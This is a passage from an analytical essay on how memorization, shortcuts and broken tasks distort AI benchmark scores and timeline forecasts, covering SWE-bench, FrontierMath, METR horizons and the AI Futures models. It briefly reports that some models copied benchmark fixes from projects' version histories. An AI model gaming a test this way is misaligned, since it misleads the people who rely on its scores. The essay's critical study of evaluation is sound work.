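People may keep using AI even when it doesn't save them time. Many developers in METR's first trial continued to use Cursor, and some said working with AI took less effort. Employers can also require their staff to use AI. He and colleagues note that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee.

Spending on AI can grow much faster than output. At one company, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

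Even a large, carefully measured speed-up may depend on the task being familiar to the model. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which GitHub's Copilot helped programmers build a JavaScript web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the task probably resembled much of the model's training data. The result therefore doesn't show that programmers would save as much time on tasks less familiar to the model.

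A more direct test would compare models with the same public score but different amounts of inflation. Suppose two models score 70% on a public coding benchmark, but on fresh problems of matched difficulty one scores 69% and the other 58%. Researchers could randomly assign the models to developers working on new tasks. If developers gained less from the model that scored 58%, that would suggest the fresh score was a better guide to usefulness than the public score. If they gained equally from both, the memorized material might be useful at work, or review and other human tasks might be hiding the difference. Merali's experiments compared models by release date and compute, not by benchmark score, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

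## Would gains from memorization still count toward transformative AI?

Suppose a model's coding score is six points too high because it memorized some of the fixes. A forecaster should subtract those points only if the memorized material wouldn't help with the work the forecast is about. Whether it would help depends on how closely the work resembles what the model has already seen.

### The argument that recall isn't enough

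Researchers try to answer questions that nobody has answered, so a stored answer is no use to them. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a person or program learns new skills. Suppose two programs score 80% on a coding test, one after practising on a million similar problems and the other after a hundred. They are equally skilled, but the second will probably learn an unfamiliar kind of problem faster. Training on leaked or near-identical test questions raises skill without raising efficiency, so on this view the resulting gain brings a model no closer to original research.

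The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati describes language models as performing approximate retrieval. Spiesberger and colleagues summarize this as the idea that some outputs are combinations of nearby training documents, weighted by similarity. If all outputs were produced this way, a model's success should fall as tasks became less like its training data, and scores on familiar tasks would be weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar ones. But a combination of existing material can still be new, so the idea doesn't settle how much a model's outputs can differ from its training data.

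### Bringing the work into the training data

Developers may not need models that cope with unfamiliar tasks, because they could collect examples of most of the valuable tasks and train on those. For example, one company's login page is much like another's, so a model with broad but shallow competence could build many of them.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise this objection to their own study of duplicates and accept that it is valid. They respond that developers who take this route should acknowledge that their scores no longer measure performance on data kept separate from training. That concerns how developers report scores, so it doesn't weaken the objection. They also argue that even a model that fills the gaps between familiar examples perfectly may lack the abilities of a model that can handle unfamiliar tasks. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't test it on real jobs.

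AI that can do most of the tasks in a job can speed the job up greatly and still be unable to take it over. If AI instantly does 95% of the work and a person does the rest, the job goes up to 20 times as fast. At 80%, the limit is five times. Now suppose AI has to complete a 20-step project without the person, and each step has an independent 95% chance of being familiar to the model. The chance that all 20 steps are familiar is only 36%. Shallow competence could therefore support forecasting an early date for faster AI research and a much later date for AI research without people.

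AI research is only partly repetitive. AI companies employ people who write training code and diagnose crashed runs every day, so they could record plenty of examples of this work. But a successful new method changes what researchers do next, and last year's records won't contain the new work.

### Problems without a published answer

Open problems in mathematics test whether a model can do more than recall a solution, provided no solution has been published. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had instead found published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

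Bloom later helped build a more careful test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), which gave AI models 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. Bloom chose them for interest and difficulty, and required that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most have received a lot of attention from mathematicians, so an existing solution is less likely to have been overlooked.

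A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The model works without internet access or human guidance, though it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

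Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. The table combines these with the original run.

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

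Astra's lead of two successes to none is small, but it probably isn't luck, because Astra solved conjectures 74 and 126 on every attempt. The repeated attempts are also evidence against a forgotten source. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of conjecture 74, and three among the four proofs of conjecture 126. A model reproducing one obscure paper would presumably give the same argument each time.

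The success rate is much less certain than the fact that Astra can solve such problems. It succeeded in two of 68 attempts, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 10%. The original run cost roughly $10,000 per solution. Across all attempts, the five solutions cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 each, partly because Astra solved some conjectures repeatedly and failed 172 attempts on 56 others.

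The Lean requirement probably makes the scores understate mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 conjectures had been solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. The rise from 2 to 17 combines different systems, budgets and numbers of attempts, so it isn't a trend at constant cost.

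The solutions will also gradually enter training data. Epoch plans to correct for this by comparing models only on conjectures that were still unsolved when their training data ended. That prevents models from recalling solutions, but the 51 conjectures left in October are ones that current models fail. As with other tests made up of such questions, the first gains could look larger than they are.

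### How much of OpenAI's October release has anyone checked?

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results from an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, or about 156 of the 372, and the rest depend on human readers to check them.

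OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture was still unchecked and hard to understand.

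A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of no independent confirmation that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were more confident about a result on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. Someone outside OpenAI had repeated the check, and the statement was nine lines and used a standard definition.

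A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September Navier–Stokes proof didn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The team's leader nevertheless thinks the code contains a solution. Forecasters can still treat a correct proof in the code as evidence of ability, even if the paper explains something else.

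Later results had more outside checking. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. Independent mathematicians ran its 17 million lines through several proof checkers and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. This is strong evidence that AI can contribute to problems people haven't already solved. But Alpöge worked with the model, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

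### How often, and at what cost?

The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the rate of claimed results is about 9%. Leech and colleagues say OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems. The true rate of full solutions will be lower if more proofs fail.

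They very roughly estimate that computing costs $100 to $1,000 per result. If that excludes failed attempts, and those cost as much as successful ones, the cost is about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Epoch's $10,000 falls within this range, but the agreement means little because the models and problems differ and Epoch required every solution to be in Lean.

The rate also depends on who chose the 4,000 problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, because the questions are so specialized or run against expert opinion. A model that can pick questions it is likely to solve will have a higher success rate than one given a fixed list. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would let outsiders judge how hard the list was.

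OpenAI also claims that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

### New answers from existing ideas

A model can't recall a complete published solution to an open problem, but it may still find most of what it needs in the literature. After OpenAI published ten results in August, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Some of the important steps in these new answers therefore came from existing work.

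Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, provides a larger example. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically sound, and a committee of five outside physicists accepted it in November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He guesses that a solution to the other half of the problem, for which no such techniques exist, is still far off.

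If Witten is right, a model can do valuable research by carrying existing methods further than people had the time or patience to. The model learns those methods from its training data, but unlike memorized answers to test questions, they also help on new problems, so knowing them isn't benchmark inflation. Even if the approximate-retrieval view is partly right about how models work, it may therefore be a poor reason to expect little research from them.

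A search for counterexamples doesn't explain most of the October results either. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 as counterexamples, and most of the others prove or disprove a general statement.

### From mathematics to other research

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because its answers can be checked. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* points out that this lets models learn from their mistakes. Understanding AI warns that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Much AI research also produces measurable results, but an experiment can take weeks and use expensive computing, so a model gets fewer chances to learn, and laboratory science is often even slower.

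Research also involves deciding what to study. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not find them, and finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. A system that resolved all 68 conjectures might still need people to choose its research problems.

### The discount for each target

A forecaster can allow for all this by estimating w, the share of the inflation that would also help with the target work. With D, g, i and r as in the earlier formula, the time to the threshold becomes

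T = (D + (1 − w)i)/(g − (1 − w)r)

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the horizon is ten times too long today and that factor doubles every year.

| Share of inflation that helps with the target | Months to threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 |
| 80% | 19 |
| 50% | 26 |
| None | 43 |

No study has measured w for any target, but it probably differs between targets. For routine software work, w could be high if the inflation comes from practice on common kinds of task, but it should be much lower if the model has memorized particular fixes. Developers of several open-source projects have already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, so nobody will pay for those fixes again, although familiarity with the projects' code remains useful.

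For AI research, w is probably lower than for routine software because only part of the work repeats. For new science it may be close to zero, since a memorized test answer is least likely to help there. The mathematics results show what models can do without a stored answer, so they don't raise w for new science. They give reason to expect real progress there, at least where a computer can check the work, but they don't show how inflated a coding or science benchmark score is. For example, a model that proves new theorems may still get several points of its SWE-bench Verified score from memorization.

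## Can benchmark forecasts also be too slow?

Memorization and shortcuts make models look better than they are, but other errors make them look worse. A test can reject correct answers, and testers can give a model poor tools or too small a budget. If these errors lower scores more than memorization and shortcuts raise them, a forecast based on those scores will predict capabilities later than they arrive, and discounting the scores will make the predicted dates even later.

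### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgments, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

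Most of these flaws lower scores. Some tests demand details that the task description never mentions, and some descriptions omit requirements or point to the wrong behaviour. Lenient tests, which pass incomplete fixes, raise scores. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. That leaves about 23% to 25% of tasks with flaws that could make a good fix fail. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, sometimes because the tests required the exact class names the maintainers had chosen.

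The best score is 80.3%, so the top model must have passed some of the 23% to 25% of tasks that OpenAI identified as flawed. Either some of those tasks were solvable despite their flaws, or the model knew the original fixes, which may well have happened. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied fixes from the projects' version histories.

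Overly strict tests also make memorization more valuable. If a test accepts only the original fix, a model that remembers that fix will pass where a model that works out a different correct fix will fail.

The audit doesn't show whether the best score was too high or too low overall. The best model failed 19.7% of the tasks, so tests that reject good work can't have lowered its score by more than 19.7 points. By the engineers' count, lenient tests can't have raised it by more than about 9 points, but OpenAI may have missed some lenient tests. Its filter drew partly on records of failed attempts, which are more likely to reveal a test that rejects good work than one that accepts bad work.

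### FrontierMath's corrections

The direction of the error is much clearer for FrontierMath, where flawed problems lowered scores on balance. In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new version but all scored higher.

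Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI consulting, reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, the hardest set, rose from about 35.4% on the old version to 72.5% on the new one. The old score implies about 17 correct answers on 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had originally failed all seven removed problems and all 12 corrected ones, then solved all 12 after correction, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%. The corrections could therefore explain nearly the whole rise, but only if every one of them helped the model. Chance or a change in the test conditions may also have contributed.

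A forecaster who combines scores from the two versions into one trend will mistake the effect of the correction for progress. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and Fable 5 scored 88% in June on the corrected version. Fixing an error that lowered models' scores can make a forecast too early unless testers rescore the older models.

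FrontierMath also has errors that can inflate scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch also checked whether the model scored higher on material OpenAI had access to. On Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI has every problem but not every solution, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems with shared solutions and 42% on the rest. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems shared with OpenAI and 55% on those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no clear sign of inflation but can't rule out an effect of several percentage points.

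### Weak setups, small budgets and ceilings

Under-elicitation means that a model scores below its ability because of the prompts, tools or budget it was given. OpenAI reported about 25% for its o3 model on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's own runs reached 18.7% at most. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software or more computing, or tested a different subset of problems. In November 2025, Epoch multiplied its limit on how much text a model could process by ten, because models were increasingly reaching it. A limit that mainly holds back newer models lowers their scores and flattens the trend.

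A fixed spending limit can have the same effect. Adamczewski and Bloom gave every model $300 per problem on FrontierMath Erdős, so GPT-6 Astra might have scored higher than 3% with a larger budget. But more spending doesn't always help. Scientific American describes a system that could consult a "council" of other models when stuck. It got six or seven out of ten, the best result of the systems tested, but some of its attempts cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer.

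Safety rules can also lower a score. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.2% on the science test GPQA Diamond when another Claude model answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The lower figure is relevant to someone who needs Fable 5 itself to answer such questions, but it is a poor measure of the model's scientific capability.

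Finally, broken tasks can keep the maximum score below 100%. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks were invalid, while OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 16%. If a model can't pass 16% of the tasks and its success rate on the others rises from 50% to 90%, its overall score rises from 42% to about 76%. Measured in log odds, the overall score improves only two thirds as much as the success rate on the other tasks.

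### Do METR's horizons understate ability?

METR's main measure requires 50% success at every task length, but the people METR hired didn't meet that standard on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online post from early 2026, argues that the fixed standard makes progress toward human level look too slow. On the curve fitted to METR's human results, the success rate falls to 50% at 98 minutes and 22% at 16 hours. The post estimates that people have about a 3% chance of completing a one-month task, but it seems to assume a calendar month. The same curve gives about 7% for METR's month of 167 working hours.

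The post instead measures the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than people. If the log odds of success are a + b log₂ t, where t is the task length and b is negative, the two curves cross at

log₂ t = (a_h − a)/(b − b_h)

where a_h and b_h are the values for people. GPT-5's curve crossed the human one at about 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours. From one model to the next, the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the 50% horizon.

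When the two slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so the result is extremely unstable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40, compared with −0.38 for people, which put the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If people had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing would have been at 36 minutes. The post warns against taking the larger figure literally and calls for better human data.

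That data is the argument's main weakness. According to the post, METR plays down its human success rates because participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks. Someone who gave up after a few hours might have been able to finish the task, and an employer wouldn't accept a 7% success rate on month-long projects.

The post answers that stronger human results would only modestly delay the date when it projects models will beat people at every task length. That date moves from September to December 2026 if people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, and to April 2027 if they succeed on 80%. But these projections depend on a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and extrapolating the slopes alone gives around 2029. One commenter objected that the slopes showed no consistent trend before Opus 4.5, and that its shallow slope might reflect poor results on short tasks. The post acknowledges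 that Opus 4.5 was somewhat less reliable on short tasks than earlier models.

A simpler argument in the post is more convincing. METR bases task lengths only on people who succeeded. Those who failed would presumably have needed longer, so the lengths are understated. More people fail on long tasks, so the understatement is probably larger there, which would make the trend too shallow. But METR's participants were new to the code. People who know a project finish much faster, so by their standard the horizons are too long.

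### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest surveyed 421 people. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened. The last column shows how many of the forecasters' 80% intervals contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | After o3's announcement | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals containing the outcome |
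|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | No change given | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | No change given | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two. Forecasters underestimated Cybench by 20 points, partly because some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

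The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because errors cancelled out. Forecasts made before o3's announcement were about 30% too low, while later ones were about 10% too high.

Some forecasters have been too cautious, but not all. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters, found that its median expert had underestimated benchmark progress. By contrast, when the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027, its scenario in which AI quickly takes over AI research, it found that events had moved more slowly than the scenario predicted.

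### Right about the score, wrong about ability

Errors in a benchmark affect any forecast that resolves on its score. The FrontierMath forecasters predicted the score almost exactly, but 42% of the test's problems contained errors. If models got no credit on the flawed problems in Tiers 1–3, a score of 40.7% would mean they had solved about 71% of the sound ones. That is an upper limit, since models probably got credit for some flawed problems. Epoch's reviewer had expected a score well above 50%, thought even 75% was reasonable, and later tried to explain why he had been too optimistic. Errors in the test may account for much of the gap between his expectation and the actual score.

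Forecasters can also be right because they correctly predict that scores will be inflated. Some expected rapid gains on SWE-bench Verified because developers optimize their models for it. If the score had reached 88% for that reason, their forecast would have looked excellent even though ability had risen less than the score.

Accurate forecasts of scores are also weak evidence of who is right about transformative AI. In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later (p = 0.39). Epoch points out that some people have longer timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress toward such machines, not because they expect lower scores.

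### Forecasts of real-world outcomes

The same survey included questions that no benchmark could settle. Forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch's corrected figure was about $6.4 billion, but even if revenue had tripled from there, which was the top of many forecasters' range for growth, it would have reached only $19.2 billion. But forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

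They also judged their own uncertainty less well on these questions. Their 80% intervals contained the outcome an average of 57.7% of the time for revenue and 73% for public concern, compared with about 81% for the benchmarks.

OpenAI's risk levels are a less independent measure, because the company defines them and assigns them partly from tests. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose. The forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 from assigning 50% to each, but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

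The revenue result is evidence against the idea that inflated scores had hidden a lack of commercial value. But it is weak evidence about AI's ability, because people and companies can pay for AI before it saves them time.

### Why the errors don't simply cancel

The earlier formula for a memorized share c extends to a test on which a further share b of the items is broken, so that the model always fails them. With accuracy p on the rest, its score and the net error are

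S = c + (1 − b − c)p

S − p = c(1 − p) − bp

The errors cancel only when true accuracy p equals c/(b + c), where c is the share of items memorized and b is the share broken. If a tenth of the items are memorized and a tenth are broken, they cancel at 50% accuracy. A model with a true accuracy of 20% scores 26%, and one with 80% scores 74%. Someone who checked a model at 50% would find no error, yet the measured gain from the weaker model to the stronger one would be 48 points instead of 60.

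Errors that offset each other on average can also make a trend much too steep. Suppose 10% of the items are broken throughout, while the memorized share grows from zero to 20%. If true accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, the score rises from 36% to 55%. The score starts four points too low and ends five points too high, so the measured gain is 19 points instead of 10.

The formula treats memorized and broken items as separate, but on SWE-bench Pro they can overlap, because a memorized fix can pass a test that rejects other correct fixes. Removing such a task removes both errors, so a forecaster can't estimate the two errors separately and subtract one from the other.

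The available evidence doesn't support a general upward adjustment to offset the discount for memorization and shortcuts. FrontierMath's flaws clearly lowered scores, but nobody has measured the net effect of SWE-bench Pro's flaws, and the case that METR's time horizons are too short depends on weak human data. An understated score on one test also can't correct an inflated score on another. FrontierMath's broken problems are a reason to raise old estimates of mathematical ability, but they don't change how much memorized fixes inflate scores on SWE-bench Verified.

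## How far do published timeline models move when inflation is assumed?

Most published forecasts combine a benchmark trend with assumptions about computing power, how much AI speeds up its own development, and what score would count as automating a job. These assumptions can make a forecast date more or less sensitive to inflation than the date formula suggests, and some already allow for part of the inflation.

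### METR's date for a one-month horizon

METR's 2025 extrapolation to mid-2029 is the simplest case, because it depends only on a trend line and a threshold. Thomas Kwa's January 2026 note for METR gives 2030. The forecast already excludes detected cheating, but it deducts nothing for memorization.

The table shows reruns of the mid-2029 forecast. In the last two rows, inflation starts at zero with GPT-2 in 2019 and makes up a fixed share of every measured doubling since.

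| Assumed inflation | Horizons too long by April 2025 | True doubling time | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 207 days | Mid-2029 |
| Constant factor of 2 | 2 times | 207 days | Early 2030 |
| Constant factor of 10 | 10 times | 207 days | Spring 2031 |
| 10% of measured growth | 2.1 times | 230 days | Summer 2030 |
| 25% of measured growth | 6.6 times | 276 days | End of 2032 |

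In the last row, 2025 horizons are less inflated than with the constant factor of 10, yet the forecast is delayed by about three and a half years instead of two. However, a 25% share is a strong assumption for a test whose tasks are mostly private.

Progress has since been faster than the 2025 forecast predicted. If the third-hand report of a one-week horizon for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months is right, a one-month horizon would arrive in spring 2027. If Astra's horizon were inflated tenfold and the inflation stayed constant, the date would move only to spring 2028, still more than a year before the 2025 forecast's date.

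### METR's choices in the analysis

In March 2026, METR re-estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in several ways. The last column of the table shows the delay if every model's horizon shrank by the same proportion, assuming horizons double three times a year.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours | 1.7 |
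| Correct for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 2.6 |
| Use private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 3.0 |
| Use private tasks and correct task lengths | 5.3 hours | 4.7 |

The first change makes Opus 4.6's record better than its actual results, yet lowers its estimated horizon. The logistic curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails an easy task. When Opus 4.6 fails a few, the fitted curve becomes shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

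METR doubts that memorization explains the drop in the private-task estimate, and suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate. About 15% of the tasks are public, and nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized RE-Bench. The model also does well on other tasks that involve optimizing a program.

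These changes affect the newest models most. For most other models, dropping the public tasks changed the horizon by 5% to 10%, and errors in task lengths had little effect before Opus 4.5. The corrections would therefore lower the trend and flatten it slightly. At METR's 89-day doubling time, the trend from the start of 2024 to Opus 4.6 covers about eight and a half doublings. The largest correction removes 1.2 of them, and only from the last model, so it would reduce the slope by less than 14%.

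Forecasters who use 80% horizons need different corrections from those who use 50% horizons. Fitting alternative curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% but raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Correcting for errors in task lengths also tends to raise the 80% horizon, but dropping the public tasks lowers it for most of the recent models. A forecaster who shortens the 80% horizons because METR's 50% horizons are probably too long could easily be adjusting in the wrong direction.

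### The model behind AI 2027

AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, relied on a more elaborate extrapolation of METR's trend. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* estimated the horizon and reliability such an AI would need on METR's tasks, the current doubling time of the horizon, and how that doubling time would change. It then added time for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and adjusted for AI's effect on its own development and for the gap between companies' internal and public models.

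Inflation would affect the model through METR's horizons, but the assumed shape of the growth curve had a large effect by itself. With every input at its median, the model gave January 2027 if growth was superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last, and September 2028 if it was exponential.

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal, criticized the model at length. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, much of the critique concerned the superexponential curve. The author of that post had already set the probability of such growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. The AI Futures Project acknowledged important limitations and a few outright errors in its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had identified moved the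 median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029.

Inflated scores did not cause that 27-month shift, which is about twice the 13 months that a constant tenfold inflation adds at three doublings a year.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the forecasters replaced that model with the one described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model extrapolates METR's 80% horizon to a required length, then adjusts for changes in compute and staff and for the help AI gives its own developers.

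Anyone who thinks METR's tasks are easier than a real job can allow for that gap in the model by raising the required length, which the forecasters state in hours on those tasks. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, asks whether an 80% horizon of one month is enough or whether an automated coder would need 100 years. Those two answers are about ten doublings apart, whereas a tenfold inflation is about three. Kwa's January note explains that the question is hard to settle because METR has no tasks that involve back-and-forth with a person. Its data therefore can't show whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback.

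Another input, the doubling difficulty growth factor, determines whether successive doublings get easier or harder. If the first doubling takes τ months and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

T = τ(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

When q is below 1, the total approaches τ/(1 − q) as n grows, so the horizon reaches infinity at a finite date. The AI Futures Project prefers this shape because it expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of every length. Its model applies q to effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms), but the table uses calendar time because the effect is easiest to see that way. The table is based on a threshold ten doublings away, a first doubling that takes four months and, in the last column, a q of 0.9.

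| Assumed inflation | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 26 |
| Constant factor of 10 | 53 | 30 |
| One of every three measured doublings | 60 | 39 |

A constant error adds only four months to the wait on the superexponential curve, because the extra doublings come at the end, when each is very short. Growing inflation still makes the wait 50% longer on both curves.

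Inflation could cause larger errors by distorting the estimate of q. If inflation grew faster each year, it could make an exponential trend look superexponential, and a forecaster would predict 26 months when the true wait was at least 40. Kwa reports that changing q alone can move the date of the automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that little data exists for estimating it. A comment under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a clearly superexponential METR trend as a reason to expect much shorter timelines, so an apparent acceleration caused by inflation could have a large effect on forecasts.

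With an exponential curve and his other settings unchanged, Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about four months brought that date back to 2030. If the whole recent speed-up were inflation, the exponential forecast would therefore slip by about four years. Kokotajlo instead attributed the speed-up to companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning. He thought they couldn't keep doing so at the same pace, so he already expected progress to slow.

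With median inputs, the new model initially predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old AI 2027 model. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from AI helping its developers, and about one year each to slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and updated inputs, mostly for the horizon trend. None of these changes corrects for inflated scores.

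### Coding uplift as separate evidence

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive without choosing a required time horizon. The one it trusts most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the method assumes uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

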